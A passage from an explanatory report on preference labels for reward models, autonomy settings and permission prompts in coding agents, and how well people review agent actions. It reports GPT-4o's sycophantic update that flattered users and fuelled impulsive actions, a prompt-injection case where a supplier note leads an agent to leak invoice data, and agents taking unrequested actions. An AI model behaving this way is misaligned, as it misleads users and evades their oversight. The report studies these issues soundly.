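The values 1 and 3 are guesses, since nobody knows whether raters mean three times as much by "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the reward model learn where one label ends and the next begins. Suppose it places these boundaries at reward gaps of 0.5, 2 and 4. For a true gap of 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose "slightly better" 35% of the time, "better" 22% and "much better" 5%, call the answers equal 20% of the time and prefer the other answer 18% of the time. Training adjusts both the rewards and the boundaries until the predicted labels fit the real ones.

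This corrects for a shift in the scale that all raters share. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted training labels by one level, accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed, because the boundaries could move too. But the model has only one set of boundaries for everyone, so it can't correct for differences between raters, such as when one says "much better" all the time and another never does.

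Raters differ in how they use labels for preference strength, so Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank compares labels only within one rater's answers. If a rater calls one preference clear and another slight, the model is trained to make the reward gap larger for the first than for the second, without assuming how much larger. If a rater calls every preference clear, only her choices are used, because her labels don't differ in strength.

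### Gains in the trained model

How much strength labels help depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of each kind on their data and tested them on RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers where one is known to be better. The model trained without strength labels scored 91.5%. The margin method did no better, while the scaled method scored 92.7%. A model trained only on the separate helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, so neither ratings nor comparisons had a clear advantage. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons, with scaling, scored 93.7%.

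Afsharrad and colleagues' method had the highest average in seven of 12 tests against other methods that use strength. On RewardBench, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a model that ignored strength. This is the largest gain in these studies, though it comes from one base model and one dataset. They also report that the errors were much smaller, with an average reward gap of 0.5 on misjudged pairs compared with 3.8. But reward units are arbitrary, and their method includes a penalty that can shrink the whole scale, so some of that drop may not be a real improvement.

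On new pairs, their model predicted the exact strength label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. How often the raters agree with one another roughly limits how accurately a model can predict their labels.

Kaufmann and colleagues found weaker support for using stated strength. They used data in which four people had judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear, and they repeated the training 30 times. Using stated strength improved the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Response time was not a useful measure of strength, perhaps because people were also answering other questions. Using agreement among the four raters improved the score by 3.0 points.

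Agreement among raters is a graded measure built from simple choices. Four people can split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, and none of them needs to know how strong her own preference is. But agreement is slightly different from strength of preference. If half of all users love long answers and the other half hate them, their preferences are strong but agreement is low.

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better AI system. Khorasani and colleagues trained language models directly on preferences with DPO, then had a separate reward model judge how often each one's answers beat those of a model trained without strength labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 800 requests, the results were:

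| Training method | Uses strength | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Yes | 54.8% |
| Margin three-quarters as large | Yes | 52.8% |
| Strength as a target probability | Yes | 45.8% |
| Correction for answer length (SimPO) | No | 58.9% |
| Length correction and margin | Yes | 56.6% |
| Length correction, margin and scale for each request | Yes | 65.3% |

Three simple ways of using preference strength helped little and in one case did harm. A method that ignored strength but corrected for answer length beat all three. The clearest improvement came from adding a learned scale that lets a preference count for less on some requests than on others. The scale could reflect requests so vague that raters were unsure what a good answer would be, but Khorasani and colleagues caution that it may also capture other errors. They ran each method once, and no people judged the results.

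### The GPT-4o thumbs episode

Ordinary ChatGPT users rate responses with a thumbs up or down, and only when they choose to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

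OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the thumbs probably amplified the sycophancy. Its early assessment was that the thumbs signal and other changes, including some involving memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

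A thumbs up may accurately report that someone liked an answer, but it is a mistake to treat a million of them as a measure of how good the answers are. More votes reduce random error but not a bias that users share. Suppose flattery raises the share of thumbs up by 5 percentage points. With 100 votes, chance alone can easily move the share by that much, so the effect is hard to see. With a million votes, chance moves it by about 0.05 points, and flattery becomes one of the most dependable ways for the model to earn reward.

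A finer scale would not have solved this problem, because a user who enjoys flattery can give it five stars. OpenAI's test before the release had the same weakness. A small number of users tried the new model, and the results looked good on measures that included their thumbs ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A thumb given seconds after an answer can't show whether the advice turned out well. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

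### Strength labels or more comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget can ask raters for strength or pay for more simple choices. Under the noise model from the robot study, it is possible to calculate how many choices measure a preference as precisely as one slider answer:

n = Φ(z) (1 − Φ(z)) / φ(z)²

Here z is the strength of the preference divided by the standard deviation of the noise, φ is the height of the normal curve at z and Φ is the area to its left. With a noise of 0.35, this gives:

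| Position on the slider without noise | Choices equal to one slider answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.35 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 |

When two responses are nearly equal, a choice between them gives almost two-thirds as much information as a slider rating, because how often people choose each one already shows how close they are. When one response is much better, nearly everyone chooses it, so it takes many choices to measure the gap. The calculation overstates the slider's advantage because it assumes that the software knows each person's saturation and ignores ratings that hit the end of the slider.

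Money is better spent on more choices than on more detail per choice when the choices are quick and come from many people who each give only a few answers. The developer can't estimate how someone uses the scale from two answers, and new pairs also teach the model about more kinds of answers. If a simpler control brings in three times as many responses, as thumbs did at Netflix, the extra responses make up for the lost detail in the first two rows of the table but not in the third.

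It is worth asking raters how strongly they prefer one option when each comparison takes a long time and the same person makes many of them. Someone who has just watched two robot videos needs only a few more seconds to place a slider. Preference strength is also more useful when the system will have to weigh a likely benefit against a rare disaster, because a ranking doesn't show how bad the disaster is. The rater still has to be able to grade her preferences consistently, and the training method has to account for how she uses the scale.

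A third option is to ask several people about the same pair and use their agreement as a measure of strength. Kaufmann and colleagues' results support this if a developer already collects several judgements per pair to check quality. Using agreement this way, their model matched the ordinary one's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. A developer who would otherwise ask one person per pair would need more judgements in total. Four judgements on each of 70 pairs make 280, compared with 100 for single judgements on 100 pairs, although the single judgements would be noisier.

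## Choosing how much an AI system may do on its own

When someone compares robot videos, software infers what she wants. She states it directly when she chooses an autonomy setting, and one careless choice can affect hundreds of actions.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Autonomy is also separate from what the agent's tools let it do. For example, an agent that runs unattended all day has a lot of autonomy even if its only tool is a calculator.

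The paper's five levels describe what is left for the user to do. The paper applies all five to the same computer-using agent and the same request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports | Plans and directs all the work |
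| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks | Edits the plan, takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works, asks for her preferences | Pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts her only about obstacles and consequential actions | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs, switches the agent off |

The levels have an order, but each step changes something different. At level 3, the user can no longer take over the work herself. At level 4, the agent stops asking what she would prefer, and at level 5, she can no longer refuse an action. None of the five levels suits a user who wants few questions but also wants to take over whenever she likes.

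### The modes of current coding agents

Coding agents give users some of the most detailed autonomy settings now available. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, has six modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what the agent may do in each without asking:

| Mode | What runs without a permission prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands |
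| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that pass an automatic check |
| Auto | Everything that passes an automatic check |
| Don't ask | Only tools that the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Plan mode normally holds back edits that "accept edits" would allow, but it can run commands that "accept edits" would ask about, so the modes can't be ranked by how much freedom they give the agent. Users change modes by pressing Shift and Tab together, and the modes don't appear in order of freedom. According to Anthropic, a user who has enabled both optional modes passes through "bypass permissions" on the way from plan mode to auto mode, so stopping one press too early turns off nearly all the checks.

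Even "bypass permissions" gives the agent less autonomy than Feng and colleagues' level 5, because the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent, and any rule she has written to block an action or require her approval for it still applies.

OpenAI uses separate controls for how much its coding agent, Codex, may do on its own. As of May 2026, one control gave the agent's commands read-only access, access to the user's project folder, or access to the whole computer. Another, the approval policy, determined whether the agent asked for approval before running any command outside a trusted set, only when it needed to go beyond the access it had, or never. By default, Codex asked before editing files outside the project or running commands that needed the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

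This arrangement separates power from autonomy, as Feng and colleagues do. An agent that can only read files but never asks for approval is very different from one that can reach the whole computer but asks before most commands. With a single slider from "cautious" to "free", a designer might reasonably put both in the middle.

Both companies also let software answer permission prompts in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In Codex, the user can hand eligible requests to a reviewer agent. OpenAI says this changes who reviews a request but gives Codex no additional access. Both options still feel like more autonomy to the user, who sees fewer prompts.

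Claude Code used to start in manual mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan when a person is at the keyboard. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it.

### A dial for a robot arm

An experiment with a robot arm comes closer to a true autonomy slider. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people pick up objects by steering the arm with a joystick, while software also steered it towards the object. A dial set α, the software's share of the steering:

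output = α × robot + (1 − α) × user

When the dial is at 0, the person steers alone, and when it is at 1, the software chooses the direction. The person controls the speed at every setting, and the arm moves only while she pushes the joystick.

Under this formula, the dial's effect depends on how well the person is already steering. If she is pushing straight towards the object, turning the dial changes nothing. If the software's direction is 30 degrees to the left of her push, the arm moves 15 degrees to the left of her push at α = 0.5, about 18 degrees at 0.6, and about 21 degrees at 0.7.

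Collier and colleagues tested how small a difference in help people could notice. Each person grasped a can of tomato paste in five pairs of attempts, without knowing the settings, and said which attempt in each pair had involved more help or whether they were equal. The two settings in a pair differed by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. On average, people got three of the five pairs right, compared with 1.7 for random guessing. More people were right than wrong when the difference was 0.2, but most called the settings equal when it was 0.1.

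By this measure, a dial with steps of 0.1 has about twice as many positions as people can tell apart. Steps of 0.2 would give six settings. This estimate is rough because each person judged each difference only once. People also tried two settings one after the other, and recognising a setting on its own would probably be harder.

People also rated their sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing the arm's movement. Ratings fell as α rose, but they didn't differ significantly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. The five settings therefore felt roughly like three levels of control: mostly the person's, shared, and mostly the robot's. With 24 people, the experiment could have missed small differences at the ends. More help also shortened the arm's path to the object, so people tended to feel most in control when the path was longest.

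### Where people left the dial

In the second part of the experiment, people set α themselves, using a dial they had practised with. Each person made eight attempts, four with a thin bottle and four with a golf ball on a tee, which required more precise steering. The dial started at 0.5 each time, and people could turn it before or during an attempt. A screen showed its value.

Of the 192 attempts, 53.6% had an average α at or near 0.5. Another 20.3% averaged around 1, and 4.7% averaged 0. In 66.7% of attempts, nobody moved the dial.

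People could set the dial before an attempt, so a dial that stayed still wasn't necessarily at its starting value. The percentages correspond to 128 attempts without movement and 103 near 0.5, so in at least 25 of the 128, the participant had picked another value beforehand. Only 64 attempts involved any movement, so people left the dial still in at least 39 of the 103 attempts near 0.5. People may therefore have simply accepted the starting value in somewhere between a fifth and a little over half of all attempts.

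People rarely made fine adjustments. Only 30 attempts (15.6%) included a noticeable change by the 0.2 standard. Nearly everyone who moved the dial during an attempt moved it only once.

Collier and colleagues started the dial in the middle to avoid pushing people towards either end, but they acknowledge that this may have drawn people to 0.5 instead. People may also have actually wanted to share the steering equally, or regarded the middle as the safe choice. Collier and colleagues think it likely that people left the dial alone because turning it distracted them from the joystick. Survey research doesn't settle the question, since people sometimes choose answers near a slider's starting position and sometimes avoid them.

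Attempts with the dial set at either end are better evidence of preference, because people had to turn it to get there. They chose values around 1 about four times as often as 0, even though high values reduced their sense of control. But five people who always chose full assistance could account for all 39 attempts around 1.

This preference for help may not apply to people who need an assistive robot. Most participants were under 25, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users. They cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control of a robot arm with full automation over three weeks. Automation took far less effort, but satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

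### Choosing "ask" in advance

People also choose the middle option when none is preselected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the study of a simulated day with an assistant, 35 of the 113 participants set standing rules before the day began. They set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each type of action, they could tell the assistant to act automatically, ask first or never do it.

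People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. The choices had an entropy of 0.87 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three options used equally often and 1 bit for an evenly balanced yes-or-no choice.

A preference for the middle option may explain some of the "ask" rules, but many participants also had opinions that a single rule couldn't express. Before the task, everyone judged two examples from each category. In one category, the examples were paying a small, necessary fee and buying an extra that the user hadn't requested. Participants judged the two examples differently in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. Someone who wants the fee paid and the extra refused has no better choice. In another 52 cases, participants wanted the assistant to ask about both examples, and 51 of these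 became "ask" rules. "Ask" was therefore often an accurate answer, though it postponed every decision.

Seven of the day's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. These included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 35 people who set rules faced 245 such actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and their "ask" rules sent 199 back to them for a decision. They approved 133 of those 199.

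The other two groups set no rules. One decided on all 18 actions, and the other decided only on the 10 that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven that went beyond the request.

| | User decides everything | Model flags actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts approved for actions beyond the request | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
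| Actions beyond the request blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the rule-setters blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who decided everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-setters and the group with the model was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the actions users requested went ahead in every group. Standing rules reduced prompts by about 40% compared with deciding everything, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

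The approval rates of 67% and 40% aren't directly comparable, because the rule-setters saw prompts only for actions they had left on "ask". Their "never" rules had already removed some actions they would probably have refused. But this can't explain the whole difference. Across all 245 actions, including those the rules settled, 60% still went ahead, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action themselves.

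The study doesn't show why people who had set rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already been careful by choosing "ask", or they may have taken a prompt as a sign that the rules were working. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led to a prompt about an action that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of these actions. They could have prevented this with a "never" rule, especially for private information, which no requested action needed to access. Yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for that category, without knowing which actions would follow.

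An approval wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the study measured whether an action went beyond the task, not whether it did harm. For example, all 31 rule-setters who received the prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is reasonable to want even if nobody requested it. People could also approve freely because the day was scripted and nobody's money or messages were at risk.

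The study is a preprint, and assignment to the groups was only partly random. Its author, Yan, later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. Without these recruits, the group has only 16 members, but the result is similar. Blocking was 25.0 points lower than when people decided everything and 19.0 points lower than with the model. Participants set four broad rules for one day, so the study doesn't show what they would have done after a month of prompts.

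### Stated preferences and real sessions

*From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) asked 272 people hypothetical questions about delegating 23 everyday tasks to an AI agent. Here too, partial delegation was the most frequent choice across the tasks. Mihale-Wilson calls the findings exploratory, and a majority may not have chosen partial delegation, but people don't appear to think of delegation as all or nothing. It is also easy to say that you would delegate part of a task when you don't have to answer the agent's questions afterwards.

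Anthropic's usage data cover people who do have to answer them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) report on users of Claude Code. The company sells the product and benefits if people trust it with longer tasks, and it published the later figures as part of its case for changing the default. The percentages also refer to different things:

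| Measure | Figure | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% | Sessions |
| Full auto-approval, users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% | Sessions |
| Interruptions, users with about 10 sessions | 5% | Turns |
| Interruptions, more experienced users | About 9% | Turns |
| Wrote a standing rule allowing shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
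| Have bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| Started in "bypass permissions" mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

A session is a whole piece of work with the agent. A turn is the part of a session from when the agent starts until it stops, and usually lasts less than a minute.

The first four figures are from a period when Claude Code started in manual mode, so users had to choose to turn on full auto-approval. The increase in its use with experience suggests that many people wanted to give the agent more freedom than the default did. Anthropic notes that some of the increase may just come from people discovering the setting.

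The figures don't necessarily show individuals changing their minds either. They include only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, while people who disliked working with the agent never reached that many sessions. Following the same accounts over time would show whether individual users changed their minds.

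### More freedom and more interruptions

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, even though they approved fewer actions in advance. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but part of the increase may come from the way Anthropic counts interruptions. If a user refuses an action at a prompt, the agent stops and she may not need to interrupt it. With auto-approval there are no prompts, so interrupting becomes her main way to object. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

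Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than vigilance. When Anthropic had its own model classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but more than nine in ten turns still ran without an interruption.

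Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures are per session and cover a workplace over time, so they don't contradict the increase per turn. They suggest that people intervene less when the agent makes fewer mistakes, as we would expect if their supervision were useful.

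### Rules that allow almost everything

The figures for June 2026 show how users avoid prompts without choosing a freer mode. In manual mode, a user can write a standing rule that allows certain shell commands (text commands that control a computer) without a prompt. A narrow rule might allow one command that runs the project's tests, while a broad one might allow every command that starts Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, the broad rule permits almost anything.

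According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules like the one for Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of the 49.5% who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one; otherwise, about half did. Either way, in many sessions that looked like manual mode, the agent had far more freedom than the name suggests.

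A user who sets a broad permission rule may not have wanted to give the AI system all the freedom the rule allows. Suppose she keeps approving Python tests one by one and wants the questions to stop. A single broad rule takes less effort than a separate rule for every test, and she may never think about what else it allows. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets such rules aside so that the automatic check can also review the commands they would have allowed.

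### Middle, default or extreme

In the experiments and the survey, people mostly chose a middle level of autonomy for the AI, but many users of Claude Code gave it almost complete freedom. One reason may be that a middle level takes little time to supervise in an experiment but much more at work. Participants in the simulated day who decided everything themselves spent about eight seconds on each prompt, or less than two and a half minutes in total. A programmer may face hundreds of prompts in a day.

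The cost of asking, measured in attention, is

time per mistake prevented = t / (p × k)

where t is the time for one prompt, p is the share of actions that the user would want to stop, and k is her chance of noticing when she sees one. Suppose that a prompt takes eight seconds, that one action in 100 is a mistake, and that she catches half of the mistakes. She then spends 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, for each mistake that she prevents. That is a good bargain if the mistake would delete a client's records, but not if she could fix it in a minute. As she learns that most mistakes in her project are easy to reverse, turning off the prompts can be a considered decision. Someone who is merely tired of them would choose the same setting.

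The default mode affects how much a user's choice reveals. When Claude Code started in manual mode, turning on auto-approval showed that a user wanted it, or at least wanted the prompts to stop. Now that sessions start in auto mode, staying there shows much less. Anthropic could test the default's influence by comparing people who signed up just before the switch with those who signed up just after it. If both groups used the same modes a few months later, preference would outweigh the default. If the later group stayed in auto mode much more often, the default would be strongly influencing which mode people use.

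Experienced users may also express degrees of control through what they do after choosing a setting. A person who turns on full auto-approval but interrupts the agent twice in an hour is steering by separate corrections, like the people who balanced a pendulum with taps. She keeps partial control over the work despite the extreme setting. This method suits software, where she can run tests and undo changes. Anthropic expects the shift towards monitoring to be slower or different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

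Narrower rules might give users an option between approving each action and allowing a whole category. Yan suggests that an assistant could notice repeated approvals and propose a rule based on them, such as allowing messages to one person but still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, a short countdown could let the assistant proceed unless the user cancels. Yan hasn't tested either idea. The proposed rules would also be based on users' approvals, and the participants who set rules approved two-thirds of the prompts for actions nobody had requested.

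## Approving or refusing single actions

A user who tells her agent to ask before acting postpones her decisions until the permission prompts appear. She may then think a command will probably do what she wants but has a small chance of deleting something she needs. Because the prompt accepts only yes or no, she must also decide what chance of deletion is too high.

The person asked to approve an action often has little information about it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems and found that some prompts request permission without any context, while most show a raw command on a single line. The command may not show everything it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run.

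An accurate description of one action can mislead too, because the harm may come from the steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request gives her a reason to refuse.

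### Noticing danger and deciding to refuse

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They had 80 unpaid volunteers approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke a restriction in the user's instructions. One group saw a short description of the action, and a second saw its exact details. A third group saw those details plus the original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but its prompt linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect.

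A reviewer can stop every dangerous action by refusing everything, so her refusals of dangerous actions mean little without her refusals of safe ones. Signal detection theory uses both to separate her ability to notice danger from her readiness to refuse. It assumes that each action gives her an impression of danger. For safe actions, the impressions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For dangerous ones, they vary around d with the same spread. She refuses when the impression exceeds a threshold k, so

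dangerous actions refused = Φ(d − k)

safe actions refused = Φ(−k)

where Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. In the first group, people refused 8.3% of the safe actions, which puts k at 1.38. They refused 45% of the dangerous ones, which then puts d at 1.26. The same calculation for every group gives:

| What the prompt showed | Dangerous actions refused | Safe actions refused | Ability (d) | Threshold (k) |
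|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| Same facts, with combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 1.07 |

With more information, people became better at spotting danger and more willing to refuse. If the first group had used the last group's threshold for refusing, it would have refused 57% of the dangerous actions, so most of the rise to 76% came from people getting better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. These values are rough because they were calculated as if the 20 people in each group were one reviewer. It is also uncertain whether the fourth prompt worked better than the third. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer dangerous actions with the fourth, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points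 more.

Better review took longer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the full log and 33 with the combined effect, and people found the two fuller prompts much more demanding. A display that helps people find errors faster can also give them false confidence. Hossain and colleagues point this out about one of the displays in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people check the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer.

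A reviewer who rarely refuses isn't necessarily careless. The threshold that costs her least is

k = d/2 + ln[(s × f) / (u × m)] / d

where s and u are the shares of safe and dangerous actions, f is the cost of refusing a safe action and m is the cost of approving a dangerous one. Suppose that one action in 100 is dangerous and that her d is 1.26. If both mistakes cost the same, her best threshold is 4.3. She would then refuse about one dangerous action in 800, and might as well approve everything. If approving a dangerous action costs 100 times as much, her best threshold drops to 0.62, and she should refuse 74% of the dangerous actions even though she will also refuse 27% of the safe ones.

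Half of the actions in the experiment were dangerous, so if wrong approvals and wrong refusals were equally bad, the best threshold would have been d/2, or between 0.63 and 0.89. All four groups used a higher threshold. They leaned towards approval, perhaps because they expected dangerous actions to be as rare as they are in ordinary use.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. By the entropy formula, an answer to a permission prompt carries at most 0.19 bits of information and an answer to a plan at most 0.96 bits, about five times as much.

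Neither the approval rate nor the entropy of the answers measures how well people review. Suppose three commands in 100 are dangerous. One user reads them all and refuses those three, while another refuses three at random without reading. Both approve 97% of the commands, with an entropy of 0.19 bits per answer, but only the first user's answers depend on what the commands do. If all 100 commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve every one, and the entropy of her answers would be zero.

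Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't support that conclusion. Users of the same product also often reject Claude's plans, which adds some evidence. But even users who review both with equal care have good reasons to reject plans more often than commands. A plan contains many choices, and a user may dislike one without finding any of them dangerous. She also loses little by sending the plan back before the work has started.

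### One dangerous command among many

A better test of review uses a command that the experimenter knows is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

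Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, the one behind Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that people tend to catch what the check misses.

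Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is only slightly above the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in everyday use. A higher threshold for refusing doesn't easily explain this alone, because a clearly dangerous command should stand out to anyone who reads it, so many testers had probably stopped reading. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, which would help settle the question. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

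The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and may not have known which commands were normal there. They may also have thought refusing would hold up the job they were paid to do. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic used the result, as it did its usage figures, to argue for the new default.

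The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did much better, refusing 45% of the dangerous actions even with the least informative prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who decided on every action blocked 60% of those that went beyond the request. The actions differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But participants in both experiments knew their job was to approve or refuse actions, while Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code. The gap is consistent with people blocking more bad actions when asked to review them than when a prompt interrupts other work.

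Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions weren't artificial, but users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions get flagged. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode falls even if it is no safer.

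### Evidence of habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning was weaker by its second appearance and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovers after a period without warnings, and changing a warning's appearance slows the decline.

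The evidence on behaviour is less clear. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) covers a 2019 attempt by Busse and colleagues to repeat an earlier study of habituation to warnings. They added a payment and used a different statistical test, and apparently did not reproduce the original result. Wang and colleagues write that people click through more than 90% of browser security warnings without reading them, but they cite interviews with security analysts about alarms. They also note that people heeded browser warnings more after researchers simplified the wording and showed the warnings less often.

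For AI agents, the largest independent dataset concerns code review. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

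Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read as carefully as before. The agents also received updates during the study, and reviewers who found better code had good reason to approve more of it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the same steady rise in approvals, but not the decline in the language of the reviews that its authors had expected.

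People who use coding agents do report becoming less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and asked 107 others about permission prompts:

| How people handle permission prompts | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
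| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

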